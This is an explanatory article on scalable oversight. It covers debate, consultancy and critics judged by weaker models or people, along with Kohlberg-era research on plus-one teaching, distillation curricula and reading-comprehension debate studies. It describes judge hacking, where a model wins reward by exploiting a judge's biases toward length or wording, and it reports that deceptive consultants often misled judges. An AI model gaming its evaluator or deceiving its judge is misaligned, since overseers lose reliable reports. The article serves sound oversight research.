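# Matching the strength of arguments and training signals to a weaker evaluator

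## What a weaker evaluator can and cannot check

Scalable oversight is AI safety research that studies how people, or AI systems they already trust, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a typical case, a large language model writes a three-page solution to a competition mathematics problem. A smaller model, which would probably have got the problem wrong on its own, reads the solution and votes on whether the final answer is right. That vote is the larger model's reward, so training makes the larger model more likely to write solutions like those approved and less likely to write ones like those rejected. No answer key is available. The problem is the same if the evaluator is a person with no mathematical training.

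Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that using the previous generation of model to judge the next one is a natural path for AI development. But the newer model's solution may be too hard for the judge to check, or it may be wrong but convincing. One group of remedies adjusts the difficulty, length or forcefulness of the argument to suit the judge.

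The judge is the party that decides whether a stronger system's answer is right. Reinforcement learning is training by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's verdicts, usually through a second model trained to predict them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model gives the verdicts.

A judge's systematic errors do more harm than random ones, which do limited harm because they favour no particular way of writing. If a judge tends to approve long solutions, long solutions earn more reward, and after enough training the model writes them whether or not they are right. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking in which a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and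 colleagues, 2026) traces judge hacking to the prior beliefs, intuitions and biases that human judges rely on. It requires no intent to deceive. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) notes, a system that learns from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highest.

Approving a wrong answer also does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

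### When checking is easier than solving

The arrangement depends on a judge being able to check work that it could not have produced, and often it can. Filling in a sudoku, for example, means trying many digits against many constraints, while checking a finished one only means reading along the rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists formalise this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the two classes as an analogy for supervision, where people can demonstrate some tasks but can only recognise when others are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot.

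The analogy makes checking look easier than it is, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks suit reinforcement learning, gives more everyday examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests can make a hard check trivial. Tasks without such aids have little else in common, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy" and "hard" to sorting all birds into ravens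 and non-ravens.

It also matters who wrote the work. If a programmer wants to hide a vulnerability, the reviewer has to check all of the code, because the programmer needs only one place that the reviewer overlooks. But if a third party claims that an attacker could get in at line 212, the reviewer only has to test that claim. Much of the hope for weak judges depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

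### Debate, consultancy and critics

Irving and his co-authors built a training method on that difference. In their debate game, two AI systems each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the debate.

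*AI safety via debate* gives the example of two players advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can follow both. The debate ends when one player has no more points that it expects to change the judge's mind. It never covers every consideration, such as beaches, prices or the weather in February. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both players are strong, each steers towards the points where the other is weakest, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge the moves of two Go champions can still tell who won by counting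 the final score.

Irving and colleagues extend the complexity analogy to show how far this could reach. Let H be a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and that returns yes or no. Alone, the judge computes H(q) for a question q, which gives the class P. If one strong system supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form

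∃x H(q, x),

"there is some x that makes the judge say yes", and this gives NP. With an opponent who may reply, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

A debate can settle questions of the form "there is an opening x such that, whatever reply y the opponent finds, the judge still says yes". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

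The result assumes perfect play and a judge that applies its procedure without error, and the 2018 paper offers it only as an analogy. Success with real judges depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, the hope is that honesty is the equilibrium strategy, meaning that neither debater could gain by switching to lies while the other's strategy stayed the same.

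Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong system argues for one answer before a judge, who may ask it questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The comparison is fairer in the open version, where the consultant chooses its own answer.

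A critic is a system that assesses or attacks another system's answer to help the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' design, a proposer writes a solution and the critic may agree or disagree with it, so both can be right. In other designs, the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, which gives it an incentive to object to good solutions as well as bad ones.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

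A debater can have two advantages over the judge. An information gap exists when the debater can see something the judge cannot, such as the text of a story. A capability gap exists when the debater reasons better than the judge, and it remains when both can see the same text. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws a similar line between questions that need knowledge the judge lacks, such as whether an injury counts as medical malpractice, and questions that need more computation than a person can manage, such as what the best move is in a game of chess.

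The distinction matters because supervising superhuman systems is mostly a problem of capability, but an information gap is much easier to create in an experiment. In 2018, few AI systems were better than people at anything one could debate in words, so Irving and his co-authors proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better. The experimenter hides a text or a picture from the judge and lets the debaters reveal parts of it.

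A judge who lacks information needs different help from one who lacks ability. A well-chosen quotation can close an information gap, because the judge only has to read it. A judge who already has the whole problem and solution gains nothing from a quotation. It needs someone to point out the faulty step and explain why it fails, and it must still be able to see that the step fails. One way to tell which gap an experiment contains is to ask whether the judge's difficulty would disappear if it saw everything the debaters see. If so, the gap is one of information. Real expertise combines knowledge with reasoning ability. A chemist has read more than a layperson and has also learned to reason about what she has read, and a short excerpt cannot convey that skill.

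### Two meanings of a strong argument

People call an argument strong when it is sound, meaning that its reasons support its conclusion, or when it is persuasive, meaning that it convinces its audience. Unlike soundness, persuasiveness depends on who the audience is.

Suppose a shop raises the price of a coat from 100 to 120, an increase of 20 percent, and later cuts it by 20 percent. The cut is 20 percent of 120, which is 24, so the final price is 96. To a reader who thinks of "20 percent" as a fixed amount, this sound argument appears to use 24 where it should use 20. The same reader would find the unsound argument, that the two changes cancel, short and obvious. If this reader's verdicts were the reward, training would push a model towards the unsound argument.

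If the second argument also states that a percentage always applies to the price on the tag that day, the same reader may accept it and can also see what is wrong with the first. The added line improves legibility, which is how easily a given reader can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Persuasiveness is different because it increases whenever the reader accepts more solutions, even wrong ones. Some researchers train strong models directly for legibility by having them write for a small verifier.

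Belief bias, as well as carelessness, can separate the two properties. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. Irving and his co-authors worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest opponent may then have no starting premise that the judge will accept.

### What can change, and how to measure the effect

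A designer can make an argument easier for a weaker judge to check by narrowing the claim. "Does line 14 follow from line 13?" is easier to answer than "Is this proof correct?" The designer can also keep to the kinds of question that people are known to answer well. Smaller steps are easier to check one by one, but there are more of them, and an obfuscated argument can still contain an error that no participant can find.

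The length and force of an argument can also be adjusted. Kenton and colleagues (2026) limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words because judges tend to favour the wordier side, but a critic with 50 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Short statements may also give a debater less room to manipulate the judge. A rule favouring calm, factual language would make arguments less forceful without shortening them. Further rounds let each side answer the other's last point, but the judge has to keep the whole exchange in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can understand only three at a time. The judge might accept each step but lose track of the overall argument.

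The remaining option is to improve the judging by training the judge, selecting people who judge well, or using several judges. A majority vote works only if the individual judges are right more often than wrong on the question at hand. If they share a mistake, the majority will be wrong more often than a single judge would be.

To compare such changes, researchers often ask how much of the possible improvement a method delivers. The performance gap recovered is

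(method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

where all three terms are scores on the same test. Take an invented example. A model that trained on a weak judge's bare approval solves 60 percent of a set of problems. The same model, trained with an answer key, solves 80 percent. With a critic helping the judge, it solves 75 percent. The gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the method did no better than the baseline, 1 means that it reached the ceiling, and a method that does harm scores below 0.

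The fraction of the gap recovered does not show how large the gap was. An improvement from 60 to 62 percent with a ceiling of 64 and an improvement from 60 to 70 percent with a ceiling of 80 both recover half the gap. The fraction's meaning also depends on the baseline and ceiling the researchers chose, and it does not show how the judge reached its verdicts.

### Losing the judge and leading the judge

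Matching can fail because the judge cannot follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge might check by its logical form without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and the unease is justified. Some questions may have no correct argument simple enough for any person to follow. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate with human judges, describes such questions and says that the approach cannot handle them unless further theoretical work provides a way.

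A judge can also fail by following an argument too readily. The talk's second worry is about blind spots, kinds of argument that people keep getting wrong however often someone corrects them. Debate might make these worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate improves judges above some level of ability, but that below it the debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The paper presents this as an intuition and allows that the threshold may differ widely from question to question. Elasky and colleagues describe a less dramatic version, in which the judge treats a critic's objection as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify. Such a judge will be right when the critic is right, but it won't have checked the objection.

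The first failure easily turns into the second. A judge who can't follow the debate but must still vote will rely on something else, perhaps confidence, length or a familiar conclusion, and training then rewards that. This is why both the 2018 proposal and the talk let the judge decline to decide. In the talk, a judge who has not seen fully satisfactory evidence can leave the verdict at 50-50, even if one debater plainly performed better. In the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by admitting ignorance if it can defend that admission against an opponent who claims to know. This condition is hard to set correctly, because a debate is also useless if the best move is always to argue that nobody can know for certain.

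## Teaching one step above the learner, in people and in language models

In the 1960s, psychologists began to test how far above a child's own reasoning an argument can be and still change how the child reasons. Their first answer was one developmental stage. Many guides to moral education recommended teaching at that level, which is called plus-one matching, but the evidence for it was weaker than the guides suggested. Machine-learning researchers now train small language models with similar rules.

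The idea grew out of the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist who wanted schools to teach morality without indoctrinating children. He saw children and adults alike as moral philosophers who form their own judgments and can revise them (Snarey and Samuelson, 2021, *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*). He wanted pupils to reach the next way of thinking themselves, rather than just agree with a teacher who announces the right answer.

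### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg presented people with moral dilemmas and scored the reasons they gave, whatever they decided. In his best-known dilemma, a druggist pays $200 for the radium in a cancer drug and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz, whose wife is dying, can raise only half the price, and people are asked whether he should steal the drug.

Kohlberg, in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), sorts moral reasoning into six stages. At stage 1, an act is wrong if punishment follows it. At stage 2, an act is right if it serves one's own needs, or someone else's in exchange for a favour. Stage 3 appeals to the approval of other people, and stage 4 to law, authority and social order. Stage 5 appeals to individual rights and to rules that a whole society has examined and agreed on, and stage 6 to universal principles chosen by conscience.

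People at the same stage of moral reasoning can give different reasons. Kohlberg asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for her funeral. In an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, boys said that he needed her to cook. Both are stage 2 answers, because both value the wife for her use to her husband.

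Kohlberg claimed that everyone moves through the stages in the same order and skips none, although a person can stop at any of them. About half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage and the rest is spread over the stages around it, which is consistent with his claim.

According to this theory, teaching should aim one stage above the learner because an argument at the learner's own stage contains nothing new, and one far above it makes no sense to the learner. For example, Kohlberg's six-year-old son once told him that fear of the police keeps people from stealing. Kohlberg replied that most people refrain because they think stealing is wrong and wouldn't want others to take things from them. His son answered that he just didn't see it, and that it would be "sort of crazy not to steal if there were no police."

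### Testing the single step

Elliot Turiel ran the first experiment in 1966. He exposed groups of children to arguments one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above, and compared them with a control group that heard none. Each child heard arguments on both sides of a dilemma, so they could pick up a way of reasoning without being pushed towards a decision. After scoring the children's reasoning again, Turiel concluded that arguments one stage above had the most effect, and that children who changed moved to the next stage up.

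Berkowitz, in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (1981), points out that Turiel found very little development, if any. The control group's scores dropped from the first test to the second, while the plus-one group's scores held roughly steady. Turiel subtracted the control group's change from the plus-one group's and counted the difference as a gain. This is ordinary practice, but here it means that the claim of moral growth rests on children whose own scores barely changed. The experiment also used only one session, which stage theory predicts should have almost no effect.

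James Rest, first with Turiel and Kohlberg in 1969 and then alone in 1973, asked why arguments one stage above a person's own should be special. He had people restate arguments from different stages in their own words to test comprehension, and rank them to test preference. In Kohlberg's summary, children understand every stage up to their own, often the next one, and occasionally the one after that. They prefer the highest stage they understand. This would make plus-one arguments ideal, since they are the most advanced that a child can both follow and like.

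Berkowitz, however, reexamined the results of Rest's 1973 study and found that the people who could follow an argument one stage above their own were mostly those who had already begun to reason that way. Half the participants understood the stage above their own almost perfectly, and the other half didn't understand it at all. Among people who had used a substantial amount of higher-stage reasoning before the experiment, 84 percent understood statements above their main stage, compared with 30 percent of the others.

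People typically preferred the highest stage that Rest showed them, which in 1973 was stage 6, even though few could have restated it accurately. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use a weaker judge, because a judge with the same preference would reward arguments that it could not follow, provided they sounded advanced.

A later experiment suggests that much of the preference for higher-stage arguments came from how they were worded. In a 1979 study that Berkowitz reports, Moran and Joniak worded the lower-stage arguments more elaborately, and people preferred them to the higher-stage ones. Kohlberg had argued in 1971 that children responding to fine words or prestige would not choose arguments one stage above their own. Their result makes that inference hard to sustain.

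### Plus-one matching in the classroom

Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg tested the idea in schools. As Kohlberg describes it, pupils at stage 2 argued with pupils at stage 3 about a dilemma, while the teacher supported and clarified the stage 3 arguments. The teacher then gave the class a new dilemma and had stage 3 pupils argue with stage 4 pupils. After four months, 35 percent of the pupils had moved up a stage, compared with 5 percent of a control group.

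That is a large difference, and it is evidence for moral discussion in general. It supports plus-one arguments in particular only if the pupils heard such arguments from someone, and the teachers seem to have supplied hardly any. Berkowitz read the transcripts that Blatt and Kohlberg had published and found Blatt pointing out contradictions, exaggerating what pupils had said and raising awkward considerations. None of Blatt's remarks was developed enough to be scored for moral stage. Transcripts from other programmes showed teachers doing much the same.

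Most teachers could not have argued one stage above a pupil, because they would first have had to know the pupil's stage. Berkowitz, who had scored more than a thousand moral interviews, thought it impractical to expect classroom teachers to master scoring them. A class also contains pupils at several stages, so an argument that is one stage above one pupil is two above another.

The higher-stage arguments may have come from other pupils rather than the teacher. In a 1977 study by Anne Colby, Kohlberg and others, classes with pupils at different stages of moral reasoning were more likely to develop than classes whose pupils reasoned alike. Blatt and Kohlberg found that middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions without a leader as from those led by a teacher.

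### How large should the step be?

Several experiments varied the size of the step more carefully. In Keasey's 1973 study, people who heard plus-one reasoning showed more development than the other groups a day later, but the advantage had disappeared after two weeks. In 1982, Lawrence Walker compared children who heard reasoning one stage above their own with children who heard reasoning two stages above. The two groups advanced about equally, and only to the next stage. This supports Kohlberg's claim that people don't skip stages, but it removes the reason for limiting arguments to one stage above the learner's own.

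Marvin Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton tested steps smaller than one stage. They paired undergraduates and left them alone to discuss written dilemmas five times over about two months. They recorded each student's main stage and any minor stage that made up at least 20 percent of the student's reasoning. A student who reasoned purely at stage 3 might have a partner who reasoned mainly at stage 3 but partly at stage 4, a difference of about one-third of a stage. Students whose partners were one-third of a stage above them developed more than those whose partners were two-thirds to a full stage above, those whose partners were at the same stage, and those who had no discussions.

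Walker's result and this one can both be right, because the learners were doing different things. A child who hears a prepared argument can take whatever makes sense and ignore the rest, but two people in conversation have to answer each other, which is difficult if they share little reasoning. Berkowitz and his co-authors likewise attributed their result to the best mixture of shared and new reasoning.

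Only a looser version of the plus-one recommendation has held up. People seem to develop when they argue with others who reason somewhat better than they do, by roughly one stage, and when someone keeps pressing them on contradictions. The exact distance matters less than the early work claimed, and the higher-stage arguments need not come from the teacher. Rest, whose studies the handbooks cited, wrote in 1980 that there was "no evidence" that plus-one modelling was the effective condition for growth.

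There are also doubts about the stages. In 1971 Kohlberg illustrated stage 6 with a young man, Richard, whose answers he had followed from age 13 to 24. By 1980 he was reporting that none of the people he had followed had reached stage 6, and he added, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, "maybe it was all my imagination in the first place". In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier test of the ordering with 234 people in three age groups. They used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people evaluate moral considerations written for them, and found no clear evidence of a specific order. Turiel himself later argued that children develop ideas about morality and social convention separately, which is hard to reconcile with a single sequence of stages.

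If the stages have no fixed order, "one stage above" has no definite meaning, and an experiment on step size measures something else, perhaps how unfamiliar or elaborate the argument was. The classroom gains would still be real changes in how pupils reasoned. But even a perfectly ordered scale would not show that those pupils gave more correct answers, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against. Kohlberg argued on philosophical grounds that the higher stages were better, and the experiments used that ranking without testing it.

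### Help that comes and goes

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky offered a way to fit teaching to a learner without relying on a sequence of stages. His zone of proximal development is the distance between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. He imagined two ten-year-olds who can both solve problems typical of an eight-year-old on their own. With some guidance, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other can only solve problems up to the nine-year-old level. A test of what they can do alone would rate them equal, even though they are ready for different lessons.

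A teacher using this idea finds the right size of step for each learner by helping and watching what happens. A judge would need to be tested with help too, because how well it checks solutions alone may not predict well how it checks them when a critic has pointed to the doubtful line.

*The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how a tutor helped thirty children, aged three to five, build a pyramid out of interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. She might reduce the number of choices, point out that two blocks did not match, bring a distracted child back to the task or show how to join a pair. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this temporary help scaffolding, because it lets a learner do what it cannot yet do alone. They also argued that a learner must be able to recognise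 a solution before being able to produce one. Otherwise, the child can't tell whether its attempts are getting closer. Scalable oversight also relies on a judge being able to recognise solutions it can't produce, but the judge never has to learn to produce them.

Scaffolding has to be removed once the learner can manage without it. A learner who always has help may never practise the difficult part, and recent experiments with AI tutors have measured the resulting loss of learning. Help can also hinder a learner who no longer needs it, which Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller named the expertise reversal effect in 2003. In work that they reviewed, trainees new to electrical circuits learned more from diagrams with explanatory text built in, but after further training they learned more from the diagrams alone.

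Their explanation begins with the limits of working memory. A novice has no stored knowledge for organising a circuit diagram, so the text does it for her. A more experienced trainee has that knowledge but still reads the text and has to reconcile it with what she knows, which takes up attention without teaching her anything. A format that suits a weak judge could therefore slow down or distract a better one, so a designer who replaces the judge with a newer model can't assume the old format still fits.

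### A curriculum for a small model

In knowledge distillation, a large language model, the teacher, produces examples or solutions, and a smaller model, the student, trains on them. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to run.

*Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a distillation method based on Vygotsky's idea and on Benjamin Bloom's mastery learning, in which pupils move on only after showing that they know the current material. The teachers were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, each with over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to the paper. The main students had about three billion.

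The method first finds out what the student lacks. The teacher divides a subject such as mathematics into small modules, for example linear equations or trigonometric identities, and both models answer test questions on each module. If P_T is the teacher's score and P_S the student's, the gap is

(P_T − P_S) / P_T.

Suppose the teacher scores 80 percent on linear equations and the student 40. The gap, as a fraction of the teacher's score, is 0.5. Any module with a gap above 0.3 counts as deficient.

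Next, the method works out which modules depend on which. It compares the student's score on one module when the student has mastered another module with its score when it has not. If the first score is 60 percent and the second is 30, the dependency is (60 − 30) / 60, or 0.5. Values above 0.3 become links in a map of prerequisites. This is a rough test, since a student that is improving at everything will show links between unrelated modules. The method then ranks the deficient modules by a weighted sum of the size of the gap (70 percent) and how strongly other modules depend on the module (30 percent). It usually keeps the top 20 to 30 percent.

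The selected modules form a sequence of stages, with prerequisites first. A mastery gate stops the student from moving on until it reaches 90 percent of the teacher's score on every module in the current stage. If it falls short on any module, the teacher writes remedial examples and training continues. A cap is meant to limit the rise in difficulty between stages to 15 percent.

As printed, the formula for the cap limits how much easier the next stage may be, not how much harder. It measures a stage's difficulty by the student's average score, which is higher when the material is easier. Suppose the student scores 40 percent on the current stage and 20 percent on the next, which is much harder. The formula subtracts 40 from 20 and checks that the result is no more than 6, which is 15 percent of 40. The result is −20, so the formula allows the jump. The appendix to He and colleagues' paper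 states the rule in terms of difficulty, so the error may be only in the notation, but anyone who copied the printed formula would build a different method.

Finally, the teacher rewrites the material for the student. It introduces a derivative as the reading on a car's speedometer before giving the formal definition. It splits long solutions into small steps with a check at the end, and discards solutions that fail. Systems of equations start with two unknowns and whole numbers. Solutions follow a fixed template and use plain language, such as "reciprocal" instead of "multiplicative inverse".

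He and colleagues then removed the parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are for the student Qwen2.5-3B with o1 as its teacher. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH competition problems, and HumanEval short programming tasks. DollyEval measures how much the student's replies to instructions overlap with reference answers. MADA is the strongest rival method they tested.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | DollyEval |
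|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.24 | 5.79 | 22.46 | 25.37 |
| MADA | 52.04 | 13.15 | 33.39 | 36.42 |
| Full method | 55.79 | 15.53 | 40.64 | 38.16 |
| No diagnosis of gaps | 54.23 | 14.92 | 39.87 | 36.72 |
| Modules in random order | 51.68 | 13.77 | 40.21 | 37.04 |
| No rewriting for the student | 54.72 | 15.01 | 36.48 | 37.61 |

The order of the modules matters most for mathematics. When they are shuffled, the student does slightly worse on GSM8K than MADA's student. Order makes almost no difference to programming, where rewriting the material matters most. The sequence of lessons can thus hold a learner back in one subject and the way they are written in another, and no single measure of difficulty covers both.

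He and colleagues also varied the two thresholds. Performance peaked with the cap near 15 percent and fell on either side, as Vygotsky's idea predicts. Making the gate stricter improved performance up to about 90 to 95 percent of the teacher's score, after which performance dipped. They suggest that stricter gates slow the student's progress and make it overfit, or learn the particular examples too closely.

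The gains are real but smaller than the headline figures suggest. The paper's abstract reports a 19.2 percent relative improvement on MATH, which for the student LLaMA3.2-3B is a rise from 11.76 to 14.02, or a little over two points. A student that has passed a series of 90 percent gates still fails most MATH problems, presumably because the gates cover only selected modules.

On at least one test, the quality of the seed examples mattered more than the teaching method. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the full method scored 6.29 percent and MADA scored 5.54 percent, a difference of much less than one problem. When He and colleagues replaced their 3,000 seed examples with 3,000 of higher quality, the score rose to 27.52 percent.

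### When the teacher is too strong

A better teacher often fails to produce a better student. Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues showed in 2020, with image classifiers, that a small model can learn less from a very large teacher than from a moderately large one. Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. Mirzadeh's team put a model of intermediate size between the two, which learned from the large model and then taught the small one.

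Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar pattern in reasoning. Models of up to three billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from larger teachers, and they often did better after training on shorter, simpler solutions. The best results came from mixing long solutions with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a smaller teacher's. The small models needed some material within their ability but could also use some beyond it, a little like Walker's children, who gained from arguments two stages up.

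Results from He and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they don't draw it themselves. In one experiment they replaced o1 with a much weaker teacher of seven billion parameters, and the student averaged 31.19 over nine tests. Averaging their results for the same student with o1 as teacher gives 31.31, about a tenth of a point higher. The small teacher was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so it had learned some of a strong model's reasoning in a form that a small model could produce.

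Edoardo Cetin, Tianyu Zhao and Yujin Tang of Sakana AI trained a teacher model to explain well from the start, whereas the usual remedy is to adjust a strong model's solutions after it has written them. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the teacher receives a question and its correct solution, and only has to write an explanation that connects them. Its reward rises when the explanation leads the student to assign a higher probability to the correct solution, and falls when the explanation would surprise a student who had seen only the question. Without that penalty, the teacher could score well by slipping in the answer or making a leap that seems natural only to someone who already knows the solution.

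A seven-billion-parameter teacher trained with this reward wrote explanations that trained students better than pipelines built on the outputs of far larger models. The explanations also helped students larger than the teacher. The teacher never had to find the solutions itself, so it didn't need to be able to solve the problems to explain them well.

### A learner and a judge have different jobs

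Sakana AI's student model stays fixed while the teacher is trained. The student reads an explanation, and the probability it then assigns to the answer becomes the teacher's reward. A judge plays almost the same role in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, except that in Sakana AI's setup the answer is already known to be correct. If the answer were wrong, the same reward would train the teacher to write explanations that lead that particular student to assign it a high probability.

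All the teaching methods depend on something like this guarantee. He et al. test the student on questions with known answers, and Kohlberg assumed that stage 4 was an improvement on stage 3. A learner is supposed to change, so the teacher can count movement in the right direction as success. Weak-to-strong training reverses the usual roles by having a stronger model learn from a weak model's labels, but the strong model is still supposed to change.

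A judge is supposed to decide correctly, which sometimes means not changing its mind, because the stronger system may be arguing for a wrong answer, as a consultant sometimes does. An argument pitched just above the judge's level might help it see a real error, or might be just advanced enough to impress it, as stage 6 arguments impressed Rest's participants. Counting how often the judge changes its mind can't distinguish the two, so the experimenter needs questions with known answers to tell whether the matched arguments were more legible or only more persuasive.

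## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Until 2024, researchers studied debate between language models mainly through reading-comprehension tests in which only the debaters could read the story. These tests come with known answers, and hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap.

The stories and questions usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The question writers had read the whole passage, and people under a tight time limit could answer only about half of the questions. Debate researchers mostly use the harder half, where most readers with 45 seconds chose wrongly and readers with unlimited time chose correctly. Most of the passages are science fiction stories, so readers can rarely answer from general knowledge.

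The experimenter gives one debater the right answer and the other the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. In the standard version, the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. Software checks each quotation word for word against the story.

### Short debates

The earliest results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question, so they could open the story but had no time to read it through. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.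 The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and accuracy was highest without them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side could point out what was wrong with the other's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each judgment. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer said that this is how bounty hunters would talk. In the rebuttal, the other writer replied that the story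 never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove, and then quoted the ship saying that its masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers.

Rebuttals like this did not raise accuracy overall. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with excerpts alone, 72.8 percent when they also saw arguments, and 72.2 percent when they saw rebuttals too. The differences were not statistically significant.

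### Human debaters and human consultants

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge, let each debate run until the judge chose to stop, and recruited people who were good at arguing. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. One round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and gave the probability that each answer was correct.

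Each judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The second term discourages judges from waiting until the debaters have quoted most of the story. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, being 95 percent sure scores −0.07 if the judge is right and −4.32 if the judge is wrong.

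Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. They also decided sooner in debates, after 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges facing a human consultant would have scored higher on average by answering 50–50 at the start and ending the session. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael's team also added consultancy months after the debates began, with a somewhat different mix of participants.

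Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, who had an incentive to withhold it. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie.

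This result is compatible with the earlier negative ones because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and her co-authors asked whether arguments help a judge who already has good excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one. None of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study saw quotations alone, so it is unclear how much of the 84 percent depended on the arguing.

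Michael's team also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, as debater and consultant. Human judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). They suggested that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as experts become more skilled, but the gaps between the human and AI conditions were too small to establish this.

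### Making debaters more persuasive

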